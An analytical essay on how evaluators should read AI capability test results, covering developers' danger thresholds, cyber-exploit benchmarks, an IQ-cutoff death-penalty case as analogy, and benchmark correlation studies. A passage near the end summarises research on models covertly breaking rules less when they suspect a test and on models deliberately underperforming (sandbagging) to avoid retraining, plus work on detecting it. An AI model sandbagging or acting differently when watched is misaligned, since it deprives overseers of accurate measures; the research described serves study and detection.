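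These reversals are a good reason to distrust claims that no machine will ever manage some task. They are a much weaker reason to trust a particular model that still fails at it, since customers have to use the model that exists. They also show why critics should make predictions. The psychologist Paul Meehl held that a good theory should be in "grave danger" of refutation, and Sühr and colleagues apply this rule to people who credit models with human traits. It applies equally to people who deny that models have them. No result could change the view of a critic who counts every failure as proof of a missing ability and every success as mere test performance. A critic who thinks a model passed the bar exam without understanding law should therefore name, in advance, a legal task that it will fail. Mancoridis and colleagues did something close to this, so results from newer models can prove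 them wrong.

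## The view that one success is enough to presume a dangerous capability

Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended test computer once in a hundred attempts. It would be too unreliable to hire as a security tester, but a criminal who can run it 300 times has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of getting in at least once. The failures matter little to him because he can see which attempt worked.

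On the precautionary view, a developer should presume that a model has a dangerous ability after the model shows it once. If failing to detect the ability would be catastrophic, the developer should act earlier, as soon as it can no longer rule the ability out.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A genuine success proves that the model can do the act under some conditions, but a failure may only reflect poor *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, training and attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. If the model described above makes 20 attempts, all of them will fail 82% of the time. Testers may also try less hard than an attacker would. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests for dangerous abilities had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought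 it unlikely that it had badly underrated its models. A model might also fail on purpose.

A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, and the evidence is stronger when the test is more likely to detect that capability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model could help someone make a weapon. If its tests would detect this ability 60% of the time, the model's failure lowers the probability only to about 4%. If they would detect it 95% of the time, failure lowers the probability to about 0.6%.

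Whether that is low enough depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If the harm is 100 times the cost of the safeguards, the cut-off is 1%, so the developer should add them after the weak test but not after the strong one. Without such a cut-off, "we cannot rule it out" would justify any restriction, because nobody can rule out an ability completely.

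Successes need checking too, because the model may have seen the answer in training, or the tester may have helped it more than she realised. A success also proves only that the model can do what it did, and the ability people fear may be broader.

### How developers define the thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets four. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses another if it could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new type. The other two concern the automation of research and systems with enough access and independence to commit disastrous sabotage.

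The policy has had no fixed tests with pass marks since October 2024, when Anthropic dropped them because it thought they might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required. Instead, the company required itself to argue that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe. The company's experts now write a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate.

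GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the most demanding standard, a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic commits itself to that standard only in some circumstances, for example when it is clearly ahead of every competitor in building a highly capable model. Its promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons does not depend on what others do.

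OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if it can find *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and build working *exploits*, programs that use those flaws to break in. It must do this without human help, at every level of severity and in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI judges this from benchmarks and expert assessments.

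The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and AI research. Its tests have a separate alert threshold below each level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level.

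### How a licensing board sets a pass mark

Boards that license nurses or pharmacists also have to turn a vague standard, "safe to practise", into a decision. Many use a method named after the psychometrician William Angoff. A panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just good enough for a licence. For each question, every panel member estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. If one member's estimates for five questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, her pass mark is their sum, 3.3 out of 5, or 66%. The board averages the members' pass marks, usually after the members have discussed their estimates and seen how real candidates did.

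The pass mark is still a judgement, and another panel might choose a different one. But the panel sets it before the candidate sits the exam, and its members don't profit if she passes.

Experts on biological weapons could set a threshold for AI in the same way. They would imagine a model only just able to help a graduate build such a weapon, then estimate its chance of success on each test task. A developer worried about missing a danger should then lower the score at which safeguards begin, unlike a nursing board worried about unsafe nurses, which can raise its pass mark.

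The main difficulty in setting a pass mark for models is that nobody has seen one that is only just capable of helping to build a weapon, whereas nurses who set a pass mark for their profession have met many borderline nurses. Tests of models also go out of date within months. Relying on written arguments is therefore defensible, but it leaves a company that profits from releasing the model to judge the evidence, under a standard that it can also revise. Anthropic changed its definition of the research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. It had a sensible reason each time, because the concept has proved hard to define, but it was still changing the standard for its own models.

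### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. The threshold for these protections was the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out this ability in Claude Opus 4, though it had done so for every earlier model.

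The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a release under ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The company therefore had to treat a doubtful case as dangerous. While upgrading the safeguards, it also had to check that the model did not need even stronger ones.

The evidence included a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic described it in the system card for Opus 4, its report on the model's safety tests. Participants who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Nobody tried to carry out a plan, so the trial could not show whether the help would have been enough in practice. Only an attack could have proved that, and the new filters would at worst block some harmless questions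 from biologists, so Anthropic was right not to wait for proof.

A developer that presumes a danger still has to decide how much protection is enough. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting the model against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model. That may well be correct, but it needs its own evidence.

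### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while it was still unsure whether the model met its Critical threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that after a few days of testing the company could not rule this out. OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the rating and identifies Astra as the company's first model at that level.

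The benchmarks alone would have been a shaky basis for it. OpenAI tested both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on building exploits for flaws that were already known:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |

OpenAI wrote the version with recent flaws because it worried that the models had learned about the older ones in training. Astra's drop from 100% to 39% is consistent with that, though the recent flaws may also be harder. Either way, the perfect score overstated what Astra could do with an unfamiliar flaw. Astra's lead over Sol was also much larger on the recent version, where it scored about seven times as high.

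Astra's unscored results are stronger evidence because they involved flaws that nobody had reported, which it cannot have memorised. During the test with recent flaws, it discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page. It did something similar with an operating system, going from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

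Read literally, OpenAI's definition requires more than these examples show. They cover a browser and an operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to flaws "of all severity levels", so OpenAI inferred the rest. The inference seems sound for a decision about safeguards, because browsers are among the most heavily defended programs, and a model that can break into one can probably break into weaker targets. Inferring success on a hard target from success on an easy one would be unsound. The successes also aren't evidence that Astra has other dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a virus that infects people.

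### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

Anthropic's research threshold concerns the speed of a company's progress, so no single success by a model could meet it. Models would meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to meet it is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. If the effective scale of AI normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means it grows 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.

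By February 2026, Anthropic was conceding that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

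The next report came out in August. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the report's public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the best estimate was just below two and was described as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

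METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company with about two and a half full-time staff. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

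Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the threshold had apparently been crossed already.

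The conclusion here depends on the burden of proof. METR's interval starts at 1.5, so it neither establishes that the rate has doubled nor rules doubling out. In August, Anthropic in effect asked for the doubling to be shown, and in November it accepted that doubling should be expected. The later approach fits the purpose of the threshold better. At this level Anthropic promises ambitious security projects and comprehensive records of its AI development, which take time to build, so a warning that arrived after the acceleration would be too late.

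However, forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check than break-ins. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers speed up. That is a respectable reason, but the removal means the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself describes as open to several interpretations.

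### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice.

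A successful break-in may require both finding a flaw and exploiting it, so the two abilities are easy to confuse. Finding a flaw might mean noticing that a program mishandles very long file names. Exploiting it means turning that mistake into control of the computer, which can be much harder. A model that is good only at exploiting flaws still needs someone else to supply them. Criminals have many to choose from, because software makers announce flaws when they repair them and many users install the repair weeks late.

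So Epoch AI's finding undermines the vague conclusion that Mythos had become superhuman at "hacking", but not the decision to restrict it, because a jump in exploitation is dangerous on its own. The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them also matters to defenders, since installing patches faster protects them against a model that exploits known flaws but not against one that finds flaws nobody has patched. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires a model to do both, so Astra could not have met it just by scoring 100% on ExploitBench, which supplies the flaws.

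The review also compares Mythos with what people already expected, which a single success cannot do. If Mythos was seven months ahead of trend, other developers' models might reach the same level within a year. Restricting it would then mainly allow time to repair software, which is worthwhile but a smaller benefit than permanently keeping the ability from criminals.

### When the same result has to justify trust

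Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym is more than enough to justify safeguards against misuse, because for that decision the developer needs to know only whether the model ever succeeds. A security firm that wants to leave the model working overnight needs to know how often it succeeds, and the same score means that it fails on more than half of the tasks. A careful evaluator therefore has to presume that the model can do harm when deciding on safeguards, and that it cannot yet do the job when deciding whether to rely on it.

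The test conditions should also differ. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards when testing for danger, because a determined attacker might get round them. A firm should test the version it will use. At launch, that version refused to write exploits even to demonstrate that a flaw was real, so the firm could not have relied on the benchmark score even as an estimate of its average performance.

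A clean test record is not enough to presume good behaviour, although a single serious violation would be enough to withdraw trust. Astra's lack of misconduct in OpenAI's test of overstepping does not show that it can be trusted near other people's computers. The tester may not have hit on the conditions that bring out misconduct, just as she may miss those that bring out a dangerous ability. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

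Precaution has a drawback that the simple comparison of catastrophe with lost sales leaves out. The people most inconvenienced by limits on hacking ability include those who defend hospitals and power stations, and OpenAI acknowledges that its checks sometimes stop legitimate defensive work. If a hospital's staff cannot use the model to find a flaw before criminals do, the safeguard has caused some of the harm it was meant to prevent. That harm belongs in *C* in the formula above and raises the probability of danger needed to justify a restriction. It also favours limiting access by user over withholding the ability from everyone. OpenAI limited access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions in this way, giving them to a small group of testers first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

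## Whether a score near a threshold can settle the matter

An Alabama prisoner who claims intellectual disability to avoid execution has to prove, among other things, that his IQ is 70 or below. Joseph Smith, who murdered a man in 1997, has taken five IQ tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All five are above the cutoff, but close enough that measurement error might explain the gap. In 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to say how courts should read such a set of scores.

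### From *Atkins* to *Smith*

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Supreme Court decided in *Atkins v. Virginia* in 2002 that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability. It reasoned that they are less to blame for their crimes and that the threat of execution is less likely to deter them. The Court left each state to decide who qualifies but mentioned medical definitions with three parts: low intellectual functioning (which IQ tests help assess), poor adaptive functioning (difficulty coping with the practical and social demands of daily life), and onset before the age of 18.

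Florida then refused to hear any other evidence of disability unless a prisoner had scored 70 or below. The prisoner in *Hall v. Florida* had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, and in 2014 the Court ruled in his favour because Florida had treated an IQ score as exact. A state may use a cutoff of 70, but it has to allow for the test's standard error of measurement. The American Psychological Association (2025), in a brief for Smith's case, puts the 95% interval for most IQ tests at about five points either side of the score. A score of 74 therefore represents a range of about 69 to 79, and a court can't reject a claim on that score alone.

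*Hall* did not explain what to do with several scores. In Smith's case, a federal trial judge called the question close, considered evidence about his daily life and found him intellectually disabled. Smith's lowest score was 72 on a test with an error of three points, so his IQ might be 69. An appeals court agreed with the trial judge in 2023, in an opinion that could be read as treating that possibility as decisive. When the Supreme Court asked for clarification, the appeals court answered that it had weighed all the evidence and that the 69 would not have been enough by itself.

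Alabama appealed again, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts may combine scores. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case in a single sentence, by five votes to four. The Arc, a disability organisation, explains that the lower court's ruling therefore stands and Smith can't be executed. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability, Geography, and a Life or Death Decision* (2026) points out that the states still have to work out how to combine scores themselves.

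### Five readings of the same scores

The result depends a good deal on the method.

| Method | Estimate of Smith's IQ |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the lowest score | 69 |
| Composite of all five | 72.9 |
| Median | 74 |
| Mean | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

Only the lower end of the lowest score meets the cutoff, and it's the worst of the five estimates. Relying on it rewards a prisoner for taking more tests. Suppose a man's true score is 76 and the standard error is three points. A single test has a 16% chance of giving him 73 or less, which would put the lower end of his range at 70 or less. If he takes five tests, the chance that at least one gives him 73 or less is 58%.

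Using the highest score, which Alabama suggested as one option, has the opposite fault. If a man's true score is exactly 70, the highest of his scores on five tests would average about 73.5, so each extra test would make his execution more likely. The American Psychological Association calls this method unsound. It also rejects taking the mean, which is more surprising because most people would average the scores.

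Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simple Averaging*, tested this on 75 people, nearly all psychology students, who knew how the IQ scale works. They had to combine results one, two and three standard deviations above average from three tests that correlated at 0.5. Fifty-eight of them gave the mean, an IQ of 130, but the right answer was 137.

### Why the composite is further from 100

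Schneider (2014), in *Why composite scores are more extreme than the average of their parts*, gives a simpler case. Someone scores 130 on each of two tests that correlate at 0.6, and the composite is 134. The composite is higher than either score because an IQ describes a person's position in the population. About 2% of people reach 130 on a single test, but fewer reach it on both, because many who do very well on one do only fairly well on the other. Someone who scores 130 on both is therefore rarer than a composite of 130 would imply.

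The same thing happens below 100. When people take several tests, their good and bad results partly cancel, so their averages are less spread out than their scores on any one test. About 4.5% of people would score 74.6 or lower on a single test. If five tests all correlate at 0.85, only about 3.6% would *average* 74.6 or lower, so the composite score for that average has to be lower than 74.6.

For *n* IQ tests that all correlate at *r*, the formula is

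composite = 100 + (sum of the distances from 100) / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

Smith's scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below 100, a total of 127. With a correlation of 0.85 between the tests, the divisor is √22, or 4.69, and the composite is 100 − 27.1 = 72.9. If the tests correlated perfectly, the divisor would be 5 and the composite would equal the mean score.

The composite is also more precise than any single score. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.96, meaning that 4% of the variation in its scores is error, and a standard error of three points. Using Weber and colleagues' formula, the combined reliability is 0.991. The composite's standard error is therefore 1.4 points, and its 95% interval runs from 70.1 to 75.7.

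So on these assumptions the lower end of the interval is a tenth of a point above the cutoff. Nobody presented such a calculation to the trial judge, and the correlation of 0.85 is only a reasonable guess for tests that Smith took over about 35 years. With a correlation of 0.75, the composite would be 71.6 and the interval would run from 68.7 to 74.5. Weber and colleagues suggest trying a range of correlations when the real ones are uncertain, and using something like the median when nobody can estimate them.

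### A flaw that all the tests share

The narrow interval also assumes that errors on different tests are independent. If a man weighs himself five times on a scale that reads two kilos heavy, the average is still two kilos too high. The Court warned in *Hall* that a test may be flawed, or the examiner may give it in the same flawed way each time, so even consistent scores are not conclusive.

Suppose that half of the error variance (the square of the standard error) on each of Smith's tests comes from something common to all five, such as poor hearing that nobody noticed. The composite stays at 72.9, but its standard error rises to 2.5 points and the interval widens to between 68.1 and 77.8. The lower end would reach the cutoff of 70 even if only a little over 2% of the error variance were shared.

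A rule based on whether the interval includes 70 would therefore let a man's life depend on a quantity that nobody can measure nearly accurately enough. The composite is still the best single estimate, provided the correlations are roughly right, but it can't support a decision that depends on a tenth of a point.

### What the justices disagreed about

The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm, Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections v. Smith* (2026) are not binding law, but they contain the fullest argument so far. Justice Alito's main objection, in dissent, was that the lower courts had asked whether Smith's IQ *could be* 70 or lower, when Smith had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it *was*. Taken alone, a score of 72 with an error of three points implies only about a one-in-four chance that the true score is 70 or less. On the composite, the chance is roughly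 2%, or about 12% if half of the error is shared. An interval that includes 70 can therefore show that a low IQ is possible without showing that it is likely.

Alito also imagined a pupil who takes a test every year and scores 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. A court that looked only at the 71 would have to go on to consider other evidence, although hardly anyone would think the pupil's IQ was 70. Alito would let courts use a composite, the median (when the intervals of all the scores overlap) or an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster. Without such rules, he argued, the outcome depends on which expert the judge believes. The lower courts had admitted that this was largely true in Smith's case.

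Justice Sotomayor agreed with the dismissal, and her strongest point concerns the evidence. None of the three experts who testified about Smith's intellectual functioning had calculated a composite, median or mean of his scores. Alabama had never asked the trial judge to combine the scores by a particular method, and it conceded that experts don't agree on one. She found no state that required a particular method. The defendants in *Hall* and *Moore v. Texas* also had several scores, all above 70, yet the Court insisted on hearing other evidence.

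Alabama's own expert also relied on more than the score. He tested Smith, who scored 74, and testified that this understated Smith's real ability, partly because of how well Smith talked with him. If courts had to rely on scores alone, they would have to ignore this opinion along with the evidence on Smith's side. Sotomayor also noted that Alito's third method, an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster, would hardly end disputes between experts.

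One of her statistical arguments is weaker. She quotes a professional association's claim that when several scores lie far below 100, *regression to the mean* suggests that the true score is lower still, but regression to the mean raises the estimate, since a very low score is more likely to contain bad luck than good. The composite effect lowers the estimate, putting Smith below four of his five scores but still above his 72.

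Alito seems right about the arithmetic, and if the law makes IQ itself the criterion, Smith probably should have lost on this point. Sotomayor treats IQ as evidence of intellectual functioning more broadly, and five scores in the low and middle 70s don't settle whether Smith's functioning is significantly subaverage. Alabama's definition supports both readings, because it requires "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning" and then adds "an IQ of 70 or below" in brackets. A more precise estimate of Smith's IQ wouldn't settle whether the legal criterion should be IQ itself or intellectual functioning.

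In the official text of the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith*, only Justice Thomas joined the part of Justice Alito's dissent that calls the lower courts' analysis unsound. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch joined only the rest, so the case should not be counted as four votes for Alito's view of Smith's scores. Among the justices who voted to dismiss, only Justice Jackson joined Justice Sotomayor's opinion, and the other three gave no reasons.

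### Which way the errors run

Alito also distrusted the 72 because anxiety, lack of sleep, mental illness and deliberate failure all tend to reduce a score. He quoted a psychiatrist who saw "no reason why" a test would overestimate anyone. If that's right, higher scores are the better guide, so Smith's 78 deserves more weight than his 72.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the dissent. To explain why 69 was an unlikely value, Alito assumed that scores form a bell curve around the true score, with errors equally common in both directions. He could answer that the bell curve covers ordinary luck and that the harmful influences are additional. But then the published intervals would be too low for everyone, and courts would need some way to correct them.

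Scores can also be too high. Someone who takes a similar test again within months, or even a few years, may do better because the tasks are familiar. Examiners sometimes give a struggling child the benefit of the doubt. Old norms also inflate scores. Performance on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, so someone who took a twenty-year-old test could gain about six points just because the comparison group was out of date. Near a cutoff of 70, that is more than the usual margin of error.

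Whether a score is more likely to be too high or too low therefore depends on the person's history and incentives. A pupil applying to a selective school has a reason to practise, while a prisoner on death row may want to fail. The American Spectator's *The Supreme Court Puts IQ on Trial Again* alleges that lawyers coach prisoners to do badly. It infers this from sharp drops in some prisoners' scores that no illness explains, but one would first have to rule out other explanations, such as a change of test.

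The order of Smith's scores is hard to reconcile with the allegation that he was faking. He scored 75 and 74 as a schoolboy, years before the murder. He scored 72 in 1998, before *Atkins*, when a low IQ was only one factor for a jury to weigh. His highest score, 78, came from a test his own side's expert gave him once a low result could have saved his life.

### How clinicians detect deliberate failure

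Psychologists can look for signs of deliberate failure in a person's answers instead of guessing at motives. In a *forced-choice* test, the examiner shows someone 50 pictures, then pairs each one with a new picture and asks which they have seen before. A person with no memory of the pictures would still get about 25 right by guessing, and would have about a 1 in 300 chance of getting 15 or fewer. Someone who scores that low has almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and chosen the wrong ones on purpose.

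Such a result is strong evidence, but it catches only people who exaggerate badly. A more careful faker will get 30 out of 50 right. Psychologists therefore use tasks that look hard but are easy even for most people with brain injuries, and they treat a score below a higher threshold, such as 45, as a warning. This catches more fakers but also raises more false alarms. People with intellectual disability are among those most likely to fail such a task without faking, so a cut-off that works for other patients can make a disabled defendant appear to be faking.

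A good examiner also looks for inconsistencies. A person who fails easy items but passes hard ones of the same kind may be choosing when to fail. School records are especially useful because the person had no death sentence to avoid as a child. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a person did his best. Nor does proof of faking establish that his real ability is normal, since a disabled person can exaggerate his disability.

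### The same errors in tests of AI

Tests of AI systems also have errors in both directions, often far larger than five IQ points. Leaked questions can raise a model's score as coaching raises a person's, and they may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on recent flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software. Leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory, which raised their scores. Faulty tests also lowered scores by rejecting correct repairs, and OpenAI found such tests in more than half of the tasks it checked from among those that models often failed.

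Weak elicitation makes a system score below its ability. Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games, but 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning. More runs without that change would not have corrected the lower score.

An evaluator has to find out why two scores differ before choosing between them. One who followed Alito and trusted the higher score would judge Astra's ability at the puzzle games correctly, because the lower score reflected a handicap, but would overestimate its ability to exploit unfamiliar flaws, for which the lower score is the better guide.

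A third kind of error appears when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in 2025 by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes training models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In the tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. This kind of error makes a model look safer than it is, and repeating the test doesn't reduce it.

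Models can also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, published in December 2024, Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test. The models found a document stating that scoring above 50% would lead to training that removed their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% right, compared with 99% when it had an incentive to do well. The experiment shows that a model of that period could deliberately underperform when its instructions and surroundings gave it a reason, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real evaluations.

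The clinicians' check for scores below chance would often miss deliberate underperformance. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25%, so a model that aims for 34% just looks weak. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025, one team built models that underperformed on purpose and another tried to tell them from honest ones. Testers who looked only at the answers failed when a model imitated a weaker model well. Training the models on a single correct example of the task restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

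That drawback hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know what the model can do, because the restored score is enough, whatever caused the earlier failure. A psychologist has no comparable way to make a reluctant prisoner do his best. The model's intent matters more when the question is whether to trust it, because deliberate underperformance would be a reason for distrust even if the hidden ability were harmless.

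### The best attempt or the average one

Even without leaks or sandbagging, an evaluator has to decide which summary of the results to compare with the threshold. Suppose two models each average 50% on a large set of tasks. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, while Model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The evaluator lets each model try every task ten times.

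| | Average | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the tasks are break-ins, Model A is much more dangerous, because a criminal with ten tries can get into nearly everything. The average score doesn't show this, so a danger threshold should use the best of many attempts, about as many as a real attacker could make. This applies only if the attacker can tell which attempts succeeded, which is easy with a break-in and harder with a recipe for a poison.

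If the tasks are invoices, a firm that accepts the first answer will get half of them wrong with either model, as the average indicates, so quoting Model A's 99.9% to this firm would be badly misleading. Model B is still more useful, since the firm can learn which invoices to give it.

Reporting the best run overstates a model's reliability even when the runs differ only by luck. Suppose a model's true average is 80% and each run has 100 separate tasks, so the standard error is four points. The best of ten runs will score about 86% on average. A company that promised 85% could then report a pass for a model that usually falls short.

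When a single run scores near a threshold, someone still has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt, as in Smith's case. If the model solves 80 tasks out of 100, the 95% interval is about 72% to 88%. A cautious developer with a danger threshold of 85% adds the safeguards, because the true rate could be as high as 88%. But it could also be as low as 72%, so a cautious customer who was promised 85% reliability refuses to rely on the model.

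## Whether AI models have one general ability or many trained ones

Even an undisputed score does not establish what else a model can do. New models usually beat old ones at mathematics, programming and general knowledge together, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons. A single ability may govern all these tasks, so that a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers train each one because customers want them all.

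A record score in mathematics is a good reason to expect better legal drafting if a model has one general ability, but if each skill is trained separately, the score shows mainly that the developer worked on mathematics. The Go program AlphaGo is a precedent for separate skills, since it was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models are a precedent for a general ability, since they had learned only to predict the next word of web text but overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Models could keep improving at everything under either explanation, but with separate skills each improvement would need its own training.

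### How strongly benchmark scores go together

Researchers look for a general ability in a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The *first principal component* is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between models. *Factor analysis* is similar but is designed to separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. If ten benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would capture little more than a tenth of the variation in a large sample of models.

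*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% for people. Some of the difference probably comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable and so raises the correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, which may also have contributed. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling the factor intelligence because the scores might reflect what the models had been taught.

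Later studies used other models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten standard benchmarks alongside their clinical tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covered major releases from 2019 to 2025. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 421 of the 548 configurations on a public leaderboard, where a configuration is a model at one effort setting. Of these 421, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

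| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | not given | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |

(The shares are only roughly comparable, since Kearns's is a share of what the tests have in common and the others are shares of all the variation.)

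The number of smaller factors is much less certain. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Zhu cites another study that found eight, and notes that the number depends on the rule used to decide how many factors to keep.

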